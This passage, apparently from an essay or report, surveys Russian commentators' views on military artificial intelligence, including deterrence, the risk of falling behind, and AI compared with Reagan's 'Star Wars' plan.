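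Other Russians have taken positions on the same questions, though not in reply to her. In *Автомат Калашникова завтрашнего дня* ("Tomorrow's Kalashnikov"), an undated article for *Zavtra*, Dmitry Zelentsov asks whether AI will transform command and begin to devise strategy in place of people. He draws on a 2021 book by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They warned that the restraints that have held since 1945 could collapse if AI gained control of weapons, because countries have no broad ban on such weapons and no clear idea of how to deter their use. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can roughly count the other's missiles, but satellites cannot show what a program is able to do.

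The mathematician Georgy Malinetsky, who heads a department at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, considers falling behind the main danger. Larina and Ovchinsky cited a report he co-wrote when they defined war in 2015. Andrei Manoilo, a political scientist who studies information warfare, thinks AI is overrated. Both could be partly right, since Russia is dangerously far behind in chips, but its soldiers have solved some urgent problems with a spool of cable rather than AI. Underestimating AI is the more serious mistake, because a country may discover it only during a war, whereas overestimating AI wastes money.

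Alexander Nemchenko (2023) would answer that the purpose of an arms race can be to make a rival waste money. In *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* ("Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning"), written for a military research centre at MGIMO, he calls AI a media counterpart of "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. He regards that plan as a geopolitical bluff. The United States never built the shield, so it is reasonable to ask whether Russia is again being frightened into an expensive race.

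The comparison was already doubtful in 2023 and has become less convincing since. Nobody outside the Pentagon could try out a space laser, whereas hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot, and AI now helps to choose targets in real wars. Nemchenko's argument still holds only as a warning about budgets. Even a technology that works can tempt a weaker country into copying the most expensive parts of a rival's programme when cheaper ones would serve it better.

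The historian Vardan Bagdasaryan considers the term "artificial intelligence" a misleading metaphor. His objection is fair when it comes to responsibility, because an officer who thinks of a program as intelligent may trust its list of targets more than the data justify. The name matters less to the military balance, because a drone that recognises a tank by comparing patterns of pixels can destroy it even if the drone understands nothing about tanks.
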